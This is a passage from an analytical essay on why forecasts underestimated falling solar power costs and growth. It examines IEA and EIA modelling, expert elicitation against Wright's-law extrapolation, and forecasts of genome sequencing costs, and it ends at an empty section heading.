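If outdated costs caused the shortfall, the prices in the model should have exceeded market prices when each edition came out. PES, a trade magazine, reports that the WEO put the cost of solar electricity in 2012 at 23–24 US cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and Europe, two to three times the market price. In 2016 Breyer told Evans that the IEA's capital cost figures were still 20–30% too high. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which publishes a yearly outlook for the United States, had a similar problem. According to RMI's *Unmoored Facts*, its cost figures for 2022 looked like market data from 2015.

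An ordinary delay in collecting data could produce errors of the size Breyer describes. If costs fall by 8% a year, figures that are two to three years old will be about 20–30% too high. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, whose author wrote a master's thesis on the agency's model, estimates that the cost data in the 2014 outlook dated from 2012 or earlier. The same delay would cause little error for coal plants, because their costs change slowly.

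The critics disagree about whether the IEA also assumed too low a learning rate, which is the percentage fall in cost for each doubling of capacity. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, told Evans that the agency assumed solar system costs would fall by 4% a year, and that 5–10% was more likely. But Energi og Klima describes the model's learning rate as high. They can both be right, because the annual fall in cost also depends on how fast capacity grows. With a learning rate of 20%, costs fall by 4% a year if capacity doubles every five and a half years, and by about 7% a year if it doubles every three. A model that projects too little solar capacity will therefore show costs falling too slowly, even if its learning rate is correct.

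Energi og Klima describes the resulting loop. High starting costs make solar uncompetitive in the model, so the model builds only what policy requires. With so few panels built, there is little learning to bring costs down. The article adds that subsidies had driven most of the market, so treating solar as policy-driven was not unreasonable at first. It has become less reasonable since. In the IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025), corporate contracts, utility contracts and plants selling at market prices account for 30% of expected renewable growth to 2030, double the share in the previous year's forecast.

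High costs alone can't explain flat additions, however. If the world has 500 GW of solar capacity and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, total capacity grows fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Koomey gives a cost reduction of 20–25% per doubling, so costs would fall by 40–49% over that period. Annual additions would stay flat only if buyers didn't respond to the lower prices. Something else in the model must have limited solar's growth, or its makers must have expected obstacles that grew as fast as costs fell.

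### Limits built into the models

Energy models often limit how fast a technology can grow or how much variable power a grid can take. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model had such limits but doesn't show that it did. The best test of such limits used a different model and a different technology, wind power. In *A sensitivity analysis of the treatment of wind energy*, Osborn, Wood, Richey and colleagues (2001) examined the model behind the EIA's 1999 outlook. In that model, wind became more expensive as its growth sped up, as good sites ran out and as its share of the grid increased. The researchers removed these penalties and limits and compared the results.

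In the ordinary projection, removing the limits made little difference because wind was too expensive to grow much anyway. With a carbon price of $100 a ton, the model projected 15 GW of wind in 2020 with the limits and 168 GW without them. Letting regions trade electricity raised the second figure to 214 GW. Osborn and colleagues warn that the high figures are not reasonable projections, since some of the limits represent real costs. But the experiment shows that such a limit is easy to miss, because it has little visible effect until the technology becomes cheap.

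Real grid limits can't explain the flat solar projections of the 2010s. Solar supplied only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2020, so most grids still had plenty of room for more. Grid limits are a more plausible explanation for the 2025 Current Policies Scenario, now that some grids have surplus power at midday.

The IEA's model also described electricity demand too coarsely, according to Energi og Klima. It used one demand curve per region for the whole year, which hid the hours and customers for which solar was already the cheapest option. The agency added an hourly model in 2016, but that model left out transmission and distribution costs, an omission that favours solar. Outsiders can't say how much each choice mattered, because the IEA published neither the model nor its reviewers' comments. Osborn and colleagues could run their experiment on the American model because they had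 access to it.

### Feedback between deployment, cost and policy

In its defence, the IEA says that policy creates demand, demand lowers costs and lower costs lead to more solar power. Its scenarios hold policy fixed, but governments respond to prices, so part of the later policy was foreseeable. Suppose a government has a fixed budget to cover the difference between solar power at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and a market price of 6 cents. If the cost of solar falls by 25%, to 9 cents, the difference halves and the same budget supports twice as much electricity. The extra deployment then lowers costs again. Once solar reaches 6 cents, the budget no longer limits deployment.

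Spending on renewables roughly followed this pattern. Evans reports that BloombergNEF described a change from "spend more, install more" before 2010 to "spend the same, install more" from 2011. A forecaster who held spending constant should therefore have expected additions to grow. The feedback can also work in reverse, as in China's recent slowdown, when governments withdraw support because they think an industry no longer needs it.

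The IEA's solar projections from 1998 onwards were already too low before China's policies changed in 2007. At that time, support in places such as Germany and California was driving the market. Chinese manufacturing, sometimes offered as a separate explanation, therefore can't account for the early misses. That explanation treats the misses as a single large surprise, in which Chinese companies built factories faster than anyone foresaw and panels became cheap everywhere.

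China's own installations don't explain the later misses either. According to pv magazine USA, the IEA counts 368 GW of new solar in China in 2025, nearly 61% of the world total. That leaves 237 GW for all other countries, more than twice what the 2018 New Policies Scenario projected for the whole world. Those countries would no doubt have built less without cheap Chinese panels. But the learning curve also predicted that panels would get cheaper as production grew, so China's factories were at least partly included in that feedback loop between production and price. To show that they were also a surprise from outside it, one would need evidence that prices fell further than the increase in production implied.

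### The rerun by Creutzig and colleagues

In a 2017 paper in *Nature Energy*, Creutzig and colleagues tried to correct several of these faults at once. They compared old projections with actual growth, then looked for causes in the models that climate researchers use and found three.

The projections fell short partly because the models oversimplified policy. They tended to represent it as a single carbon price and assumed that society always chooses the cheapest option. Real governments offered guaranteed prices or set quotas for renewable power, and some households paid extra for panels because they liked them. Solar modules had also become about 23% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, which many models reflected poorly. Finally, the models overestimated how cheap competing technologies, such as nuclear power and carbon capture, would become. That would hold down solar's share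 even in a model that had solar's costs exactly right.

The researchers then reran REMIND, a model of the world's energy system, economy and climate from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They updated it with observed solar capacity growth and costs, and revised how it handled learning. According to PIK's *Solar energy underestimated by a factor of three* (2017), they also added more detail on grid expansion, storage and other ways of integrating solar power. In the new runs, solar supplied 30–50% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with about 5–17% in the earlier scenarios.

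The difference between 30% and 50% comes from the floor cost, the level at which learning stops. Suppose a modeller sets the floor at 40% of today's cost. If costs fall 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, solar reaches the floor after three and a half doublings, when cumulative production has grown about elevenfold. Because solar is growing fast, even a floor that seems to leave plenty of room for costs to fall can end the feedback between production and cost within a decade or so.

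The rerun shows that reasonable changes to the inputs can triple the result, but not which change mattered most, because several were made at once. The earlier range also came from a comparison of scenarios, so part of the gap may reflect differences between REMIND and other models. Creutzig presents the result as solar's share without subsidies, but The Washington Post's *We’ve been underestimating the solar industry’s momentum* reports that the updated model assumes a future global carbon price, which makes coal and gas more expensive. Most of the older models assumed one too, so the carbon price probably doesn't explain the difference between the new result and the old. Without a carbon price, though, there could be less solar power than in either the 30% or the 50% run.

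### Caution and loyalty to older fuels

A forecaster who fears looking foolish may prefer small revisions, or may think it safer to be too low along with everyone else than too high alone. There is little direct evidence that this happened. The closest is a remark by Joseph DeCarolis, then head of the EIA, about carbon emissions that had turned out lower than projected. MIT quotes him as saying that a statistical agency looks carefully at the data and that "it can take some time to identify the signal through the noise", which describes slowness rather than fear. If the IEA kept its forecasts low to protect its reputation, this was no longer working by 2019, when PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* suggested that the forecasts should carry a warning notice.

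Critics have stronger evidence when they accuse the IEA of favouring older fuels. Western governments founded the agency in the 1970s to coordinate their response to oil crises. If that history shaped its projections, they should be too high for established technologies as well as too low for new ones. Sven Teske found this pattern when he reviewed the agency's outlooks from 2000 to 2020 for the University of Technology Sydney. The outlooks were too optimistic about fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture, and they left out offshore wind until it was supplying significant amounts of electricity. Teske thinks the agency consistently preferred scenarios that would disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible.

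The pattern is real, but it can arise without any loyalty to older fuels. Energy supplies must add up to demand, so a model that projects too little solar power will project too much of something else. Greenpeace's projections were too low as well, so loyalty to older fuels can at most explain why the IEA's errors were larger. *Looking the wrong way* (Gilbert and Sovacool, 2016) examined twelve years of EIA projections and found that they were too low for most types of renewable energy over the medium and long term. It attributes these errors to faults in the underlying model.

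Projected solar growth seems to vary with the type of organisation that makes the scenario. *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology* (Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2021) collected 1,550 scenarios and used statistical learning to find which features went with high or low solar growth. Policy assumptions mattered most across the whole set, but Eker's *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty* explains that the type of organisation and the scope of the model mattered most among the 190 scenarios from outside the IPCC's reports. An initial analysis found the highest growth in scenarios from renewable energy companies and consultancies.

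This is evidence that institutions differ, but not that loyalty is the reason. Only 116 of the scenarios included cost data, so the researchers couldn't check whether organisations with low solar projections had assumed higher costs. This seems likely for the IPCC scenarios, because they had less solar power and higher capital costs than the rest.

### Which causes could operate in other fields?

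Several of these faults are specific to energy modelling. Only electricity models need limits on variable power or a curve of hourly demand, and few other fields have an official convention of assuming that current laws will stay in place. Excessive optimism about nuclear power and carbon capture lowers the projections for solar because all three compete to meet a fixed demand. A forecaster predicting the price of a single product doesn't have to divide a fixed total among competitors.

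Old data can mislead forecasters in any field, but it causes larger errors when the quantity being forecast changes quickly. If a quantity grows 30% a year, a two-year-old figure is 41% too low, compared with only 4% if it grows 2% a year. This may be another reason the IEA forecast energy demand better than solar power.

Feedback loops are also common outside energy. When wider use makes a product cheaper or better, and this attracts more users, a forecaster who holds one part of the loop fixed will project too little growth. The same happens when a forecaster assumes a floor on costs or a ceiling on growth that nobody has measured.

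Climate modellers calibrated their scenarios to the IEA's and so repeated its mistake. The same can happen in any field where one institution supplies the reference figures.

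## How well did experts predict the falling cost of solar and other energy technologies?

Many projections of solar capacity were too low partly because they used old prices and assumed that costs would fall slowly as production grew. Unlike those projections, cost forecasts also let researchers compare expert judgment with simple extrapolation from past data. They have asked specialists to estimate future costs, with probabilities, and then checked which method came closer to the actual costs.

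### Wright's law and a fixed yearly decline

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that aeroplanes become cheaper in a regular way as manufacturers build more of them. According to Scientific American, he took the cost to be proportional to an inverse power of the number built. In symbols,

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production (everything made so far), C₀ is the cost when that total stood at Q₀, and b measures how strongly costs respond. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. After five doublings, cumulative production has grown 32-fold and the cost is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its starting value. Later doublings require far more production. An industry that has built 1 GW needs to build another 31 GW for its first five doublings, and 992 GW for the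 next five.

The main alternative assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much the industry produces:

C = C₀ × e^(−rt)

Researchers call a fixed yearly percentage decline in cost a generalised form of Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, Wright's law implies a yearly decline of r = b × g, so both laws predict the same costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) credit this point to earlier work by Sahal, and found that production tends to grow exponentially. They tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the generalised Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

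The laws give different forecasts when production stops growing. Suppose annual production has grown 30% a year for decades and then stays level. Ten more years at that level multiply cumulative production by 3.3, which is 1.7 doublings, and at a 20% learning rate the cost falls by 32%. If production had kept growing, the cost would have fallen by 57%. A forecaster who assumes a fixed yearly decline will predict 57% in both cases. Solar power may soon show which forecast is more accurate, if annual additions stay near their 2025 level. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) mentions some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology has saturated its market, which would favour the fixed decline.

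Steady growth also makes it hard to tell whether production lowers costs at all. Manufacturers may learn to cut costs by building more. But lower prices also attract buyers, so falling costs may instead raise production, as RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, points out. Or research done elsewhere may lower costs while production grows for other reasons. Suppose university research cuts the cost of a product by 8.5% a year while cumulative production happens to double every two and a half years. A chart of cost against cumulative production will then show a 20% learning rate, even though making the product did nothing to lower its cost.

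Whether production itself lowers costs matters to a government considering subsidies for early buyers, because the subsidies would reduce future costs only if it does. It matters less to someone forecasting costs during steady growth. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress. They use production as a measurable proxy for effort and research, and don't claim that it lowers costs directly. They reached similar conclusions when they repeated their work assuming a fixed yearly decline in costs.

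Either formula can fail when the product changes. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. Modellers also have to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water), the same learning rate leads to materially different forecasts under different assumptions about how experience spreads between regions and designs.

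### From a trend to a probability

Extending a line through past costs gives a single number for each future year but doesn't show how uncertain that number is. Farmer and Lafond measured how wrong such forecasts usually are by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from earlier data and comparing them with what happened. They averaged the last five yearly changes in a technology's cost and extended that average for up to 20 years, then moved the starting date forward a year and repeated the process. For 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, solar modules and Japanese beer, this produced 6,391 forecasts. Their random-walk model separates errors caused by misestimating the growth rate from those caused by chance.

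Errors for transistors and beer are not directly comparable, because transistor prices are much more volatile. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the amount that errors should grow with the horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same bell-shaped distribution. The squared errors were at first about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond added a single parameter for this correlation, the errors fit the distribution. They chose the parameter's value to match these same errors, so the fit is a weaker test than it looks, though one value had to work at all 20 horizons.

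Across many technologies, they found no significant bias in either direction when simple extrapolations were used to forecast costs up to 11 years ahead. Over longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

The sample favours extrapolation, however. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and only a select group has improved exponentially.

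Farmer and Lafond also made a forecast for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the preceding 33 years, the price had fallen by about 10% a year on average, though yearly changes typically differed from that average by 15 percentage points. Their formula gives a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to just over $1. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

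That range is wide for a technology with such a well-known trend, partly because module prices moved far from the trend in the early 2000s. Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improve fastest tend to be the most volatile, which makes their future costs the hardest to predict.

### Experts and models compared

An expert elicitation is a structured survey that asks specialists for probabilities as well as a best guess. An expert might give a middle estimate of a future cost, a low estimate that the actual cost has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If experts judge their uncertainty well, the actual cost will fall between the low and high estimates 90% of the time.

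In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecast ranges with actual costs in 2019. They could do this for six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser. They also tested four models that predicted costs from either the amount installed or the passage of time. All the forecasts started at most ten years before 2019.

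The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the observed costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, though how often varied by model. The models' medians were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. However, the median forecasts from both the models and the experts were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies.

A forecast range is more likely to contain the actual value if it is centered closer to that value or if it is simply wider. A range from one cent to a thousand dollars for the cost of a solar module would always contain the actual cost, but it would be too wide to be useful. Width probably explains some of the models' advantage, because the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models' when Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030. But the models' medians were also closer to the actual values,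 which wider ranges can't explain.

Meng and colleagues think that all the methods fell short because widespread policies and social and market forces were causing a structural change in the energy sector. Extending past trends can't predict such a change, and the experts evidently didn't foresee enough of it either. The results cover one period and a group of related technologies. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the research institutes involved, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases.

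The warning is well founded. If the six technologies were independent, forecasts that were equally likely to be too high or too low would be too high for at least five of them about 11% of the time. But the technologies are clearly not independent, since two are forms of wind power and two are electrolysers. With an average correlation of 0.5, six results carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The study is good evidence that energy forecasters underestimated progress in the 2010s, but weak evidence that technology forecasters generally do.

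### Why experts' ranges are too narrow

*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 surveys in which 169 experts estimated the costs of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture in 2030. It calls overconfidence a persistent problem and shows that the choice of experts and the survey design affect how confident the answers are. An expert's narrow range may therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked the question.

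Experts may also overlook factors outside their speciality. An engineer who knows solar cells well may give little thought to Chinese industrial policy or German subsidies. A new elicitation method has technical specialists and experts on policy and technology adoption build on each other's judgements over several rounds. In a pilot study of the method, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. The method is a plausible remedy for the kind of error that Meng and colleagues describe, though wider ranges don't by themselves bring the middle estimate closer to the truth.

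Ajay Gambhir, who researches energy costs, suggests that fear of ridicule makes experts' forecasts too cautious. He told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% drop in ten years. Solar systems did become about 80% cheaper between 2010 and 2020. But Gambhir's explanation is one researcher's opinion about his colleagues' motives, and experts who sincerely expected slow progress would have made the same forecasts.

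Wind power costs fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs to fall a further 37–49% by 2050, to 50% below the level forecast in the 2015 survey. The paper attributes the lower forecast both to the cost reductions between the surveys and to expected further advances.

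A halving in five years is a large revision, but one revision isn't enough to tell whether anyone could have predicted the change. The new forecast implies that wind costs will fall by roughly 1.5–2% a year, whereas Way and colleagues put the rate of recent decades near 10%. The panel started from the lower current cost but still expected much slower progress from then on. The IEA's solar projections followed the same pattern. Wind costs may be close to their minimum, but the earlier panel's record is a reason to want evidence that progress will slow.

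### The models behind climate policy

Experts also express views about cost in the assumptions they put into models. Integrated assessment models, which the IPCC relies on, combine energy, the economy and the climate to find affordable ways of limiting warming. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams for the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. Projected costs fell by 2.6% a year on average, and none fell by as much as 6% a year, while actual costs fell by 15% a year.

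The projections provide less evidence than their number suggests, because nine teams made all of them and compared results in a joint project. The modelers also intend their results as projections, not forecasts. Even so, if the scenarios had covered the range of plausible costs, at least a few would have come near the outcome.

One cause was that modellers had set floors below which costs could not fall. Wright's law can produce runaway growth in a model that chooses the cheapest option and assumes perfect foresight, because building more solar lowers its future cost, which leads the model to build even more. Modellers add growth limits and cost floors to prevent this. Way and colleagues collected the cost floors reported between 1997 and 2020 and found that actual solar costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for such floors. Gambhir is less sure, and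 told Quartz that prices could still hit floors as they fell. Solar prices had just risen in early 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, was expensive.

Way and colleagues leave out the floors and apply Wright's law with error ranges, much as Farmer and Lafond did for the fixed yearly decline. In tests on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the method's 95% ranges. It did less well for electrolysers, whose record is short and volatile. But these tests used the amount of each technology that the world actually built, which a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict.

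Better evidence comes from a forecast published in 2010, which used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020, without error ranges. According to Way and colleagues, it was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time. Because it was published ten years in advance, hindsight can't explain its accuracy. But it is a single forecast, and it covers a technology that later became well known for its falling cost.

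Way and colleagues expect solar electricity to cost between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with 95% probability, if the world stops using fossil fuels by around the middle of the century. They also estimate a roughly 80% chance that this fast transition would cost less than keeping the present energy system. Their forecasts use data up to 2020. Solar costs have kept falling since then, which fits the predicted direction, but the range is so wide that it is hard to contradict with a few years of data.

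### Have cost projections caught up?

*Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) examined whether forecasters, who now know about these errors, have corrected them. It reviewed 40 studies published from 2020 onwards, with more than 150 scenarios for the world and for countries from Chile to Japan. An earlier review of about 20 studies from before 2019 had found that most overestimated costs. The newer projections are closer to the historical trend, but the researchers still consider them too pessimistic. Christian Breyer, a co-author, is a long-standing critic of the IEA's solar projections.

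| Technology | Observed cost per kilowatt | Projected for 2030 | Projected for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar plants | about $500 (end of 2023) | $350–1,050 | $160–630 |
| Rooftop solar | $883 (start of 2023) | $530–1,010 | $330–685 |
| Onshore wind | $770–2,100 | $940–1,660 | not given |

The case that experts were too pessimistic is strongest for large solar plants. By the end of 2023, these plants cost less on average than many studies had projected for 2030, and less than some had projected for 2050. Most projections fall until about 2030 and then flatten. For the United States, projected investment costs in 2050 are 30% higher than current costs. For onshore wind, the projections for 2030 are all within the range of today's costs, so they give less reason to suspect a bias.

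Some of the gap for solar reflects geography. The observed cost is a world average, while many of the projections are for single countries with their own labour costs, permit fees and taxes. The highest projection for 2025, about $1,600 per kilowatt, is for Egypt and may reflect the cost of building there as much as the price of panels. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues attribute the spread between studies to regional costs, old data and different learning rates. Nobody can score projections for 2050 yet, but any at or above the present cost will be right only if there is no net fall in cost over a quarter of a century, and the forecasters should be able to explain why they expect that.

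### How much would extrapolation have gained?

A rough calculation for solar from 2010 to 2020 could start with a forecaster in 2010 who ignored all expert opinion and assumed that costs would keep falling at their long-run rate of about 10% a year.

| Prediction for solar system costs | Yearly fall | Share of 2010 cost left in 2020 | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 77% | 3.9 |
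| Fastest of the projections | under 6% | over 54% | over 2.7 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Actual | 15% | 20% | 1 |

Extrapolation would have removed a little over half of the average projection's error, measured as the logarithm of the ratio, but would still have been too high by a factor of 1.8. This calculation slightly overstates how well extrapolation would have done, because the 10% figure is for solar modules and includes the steep price falls just after 2010. The other rows are for whole systems, whose wiring, frames and installation have not become cheaper as fast as modules.

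Choosing what to extrapolate also takes judgement. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) describe past forecasts that overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated them for offshore wind. Extending each technology's past trend would have avoided much of the error about nuclear power, because its costs were already rising. But this method would have been slow to predict cost reductions for any technology whose costs had only just begun to fall.

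A new technology has no cost trend to extend, so experts are often the only source of forecasts, but they may do better when they don't have to predict costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for existing technologies with similar ratings. Simple, standardised products such as solar panels tend to have higher learning rates than large plants that engineers design one at a time. In a test on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the method's projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. Its developers already knew those costs, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones, so the method still needs to be tested on future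 costs.

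## Did experts underestimate how fast genome sequencing would become cheap?

People who argue that experts underestimate exponential trends often cite genome sequencing alongside solar power, because its cost fell far faster than it would have under Moore's law. But Moore's law describes computer chips, and experts had no need to assume that sequencing would follow it. Judging whether they were wrong requires looking at what they forecast, and the clearest forecasts are in the US government's plans for funding the technology.

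### What the cost figures measure

Sequencing means reading the order of the four chemical bases that make up DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion of them, too many to read in one go. Laboratories break the DNA into pieces, read the pieces and use computers to work out how they fit together, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). For accuracy, they read each base several times on average, and this average is called the coverage.

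NHGRI began collecting cost data from the sequencing centres it funds in 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that the resulting cost per genome is a calculation and not the bill for an actual genome. The centres reported what they spent to produce a million bases of raw sequence (a megabase), and NHGRI scaled this up:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage.

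In October 2007, sequencing a megabase of DNA cost $397, so a genome cost about $7.1 million at the assumed sixfold coverage. Until 2009, most of the DNA that the centres sequenced was not human.

According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, basic data processing and the sequencing machines, whose price NHGRI spreads over three years. They leave out quality control, the development of new technology, and later analysis such as assembling the genome and interpreting its variants.

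### The fall in cost from 2001 to 2022

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* shows the whole series of sequencing costs beside the costs implied by Moore's law from the same starting point.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Moore's law at end | Time for actual cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | $11.9 million | 20 months |
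| Oct 2007 – Jan 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | $2.7 million | 5 months |
| Jan 2012 – May 2022 | $7,666 | $525 | $78,229 | 32 months |

Over the whole period the cost fell about 180,000-fold, while Moore's law would have implied a fall of about 1,200-fold. Sequencing was only slightly ahead of Moore's law until October 2007, and it gained almost all of its lead in the next four years. Since early 2012 its cost has fallen more slowly than Moore's law would imply. In October 2015 a genome cost about 1/600 of the Moore's law figure, and by May 2022 it cost about 1/150.

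The cost trend broke around 2008 because the sequencing method changed. The figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, which the Human Genome Project used to produce the first human genome sequence. Sanger sequencing copies DNA into fragments that each end in a labelled base, then sorts the fragments by length. The newer machines attach huge numbers of DNA fragments to a surface and read them all in parallel, adding one base at a time.

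NHGRI began using data from the new machines in its cost series in January 2008, although Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the faster decline to 2006 or 2007. The break may therefore look more sudden in the data than it was. However, the new machines read much shorter pieces of DNA, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from 6-fold to 30-fold. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of raw sequence fell by a factor of 26, but the cost of a genome fell by a factor of only about five.

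The product also changed, because the figures since 2008 are for "re-sequencing", in which a laboratory lines up its short reads against an existing human genome. Assembling a genome without such a guide requires more coverage, so it costs more.

After 2012, sequencing costs fell slowly and unevenly. The cost fell by less than half between January 2012 and April 2015, then by two-thirds in a single quarter. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute that drop to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used much the same chemistry but ran many machines in parallel. From July 2015 to May 2022, the cost halved only about once every five years. Illumina dominated production at the centres by 2013, and weak competition may partly explain the slowdown, but the cost data can't show this.

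### What the planners expected

The earliest cost estimates were for the Human Genome Project. At a workshop in 1985, scientists expected it to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years. In 1988, a National Academy of Sciences report proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, or $3 billion. The project took thirteen years and cost $2.7 billion, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. The 1985 estimate was far too low, since the draft sequence alone cost about $300 million, and the 1988 estimate was about 10% too high.

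The phrase "$1,000 genome" dates from an NHGRI planning meeting in December 2001, when a genome cost more than $70 million. In February 2004 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NHGRI is part, issued two calls for research proposals based on the idea. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) set a target of $100,000 and suggested that a suitable technology might reach proof of principle, or even early commercial use, within five years. NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004) set a target of $1,000, which NIH expected to take "as much as ten years". Jeffery Schloss, who directed the programme, told The Scientist, "I think the science is ready" (*NIH offers $1000 genome grant*).

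These were targets, but each came with an estimate of how long it would take, so we can compare them with what happened. They also required much faster progress than Moore's law. NIH estimated the cost at the time as $10–50 million and wanted to cut it by a factor of at least 10,000. Doing that in ten years would mean halving the cost every nine months. Moore's law would have cut it only 32-fold over the same period.

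NIH expected to reach its cost targets with new methods rather than by improving Sanger sequencing, the existing one. It reported that most researchers in the field expected the cost of Sanger sequencing to halve only a few more times, with a realistic lower limit of perhaps $5 million per genome. The last Sanger figure in NHGRI's series, $7.1 million, is consistent with that. NIH pointed to sequencing by extension for the hundredfold reduction, and the new machines did use that approach. It thought nanopores, which read a DNA strand as it passes through a tiny hole, were the most familiar candidate for the $1,000 genome. It was too optimistic about their role, or at least too early, because the machines behind the later fall in NHGRI's series used sequencing by extension.

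The National Research Council's *What Will It Take to Sequence an Individual's Genome for Under $1,000* (2006) describes a working group in which scientists again discussed the $1,000 goal. Ron Davis, a Stanford geneticist, thought it "technically feasible in 10 years". Robert Waterston, who had worked on the first human genome, said it would be done. The most sceptical remark came from Shaying Zhao, a molecular biologist at the University of Georgia, who called a $1,000 genome "still impossible with the current methods", even with cheaper dyes. Zhao was arguing that the field needed a radical change of method, which it later got, so the remark was not a failed prediction.

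The group's doubts were mostly about medicine. Several members questioned whether doctors would know how to use a patient's genome, however little sequencing cost.

### Promises from companies

Companies made bolder forecasts than the government. Waterston told the working group that Solexa, which was developing one of the new machines, said a model due the following year would sequence a genome at ten-fold coverage for $100,000. Based on NHGRI's cost per megabase, a genome at that coverage cost about $114,000 in October 2008 and $78,000 in January 2009. Solexa's forecast was therefore one or two years too early, although the company may not have counted all the costs that NHGRI does.

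In January 2012 the manufacturer Life Technologies said its new machine would sequence a genome for $1,000, in a day, within twelve months. A year later the cost in NHGRI's series was $5,671. The promise went only slightly beyond the recent trend. At the pace of the preceding four years, the cost would have reached $1,000 by April 2013, but that trend was ending when the company made its promise.

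Illumina announced the $1,000 genome in January 2014, when it launched the HiSeq X Ten. That figure left out overheads such as electricity, and a customer first had to spend about $10 million on machines. NHGRI, which counted more of the costs, put the cost of a genome at $4,008 that month.

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | NHGRI cost when due | First reached in NHGRI's series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
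| $100,000 (NIH) | February 2004 | about February 2009 | $154,714 (April) | October 2009 |
| $1,000 (NIH) | February 2004 | about February 2014 | $4,008 (January) | February 2019 |
| $1,000 (Davis) | 2006 | about 2016 | $1,176–1,508 | February 2019 |
| $1,000 (Life Technologies) | January 2012 | January 2013 | $5,671 | February 2019 |

All four forecasts were too optimistic by this measure. The government's first target was met less than a year late, and NHGRI announced in 2010 that its programme had passed $100,000 the year before. The second target was met five years late, though the cost had fallen to $1,015 by February 2017. Davis said only that a $1,000 genome was technically feasible, and a cost within about 50% of that goal arguably supports this.

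The delay was longer by NIH's original definition of the $1,000 genome. NIH asked for technology that could eventually assemble a genome from scratch for about $1,000, to at least the quality of the mouse genome published in 2002. It expected re-sequencing, which is easier, to take less than ten years. The genomes in NHGRI's recent figures are re-sequenced, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome of 2020 "is really the $1000 alignment". Sequencing with the longer reads that make assembly easier still costs more than $1,000.

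### The $100 genome and the position in 2025 and 2026

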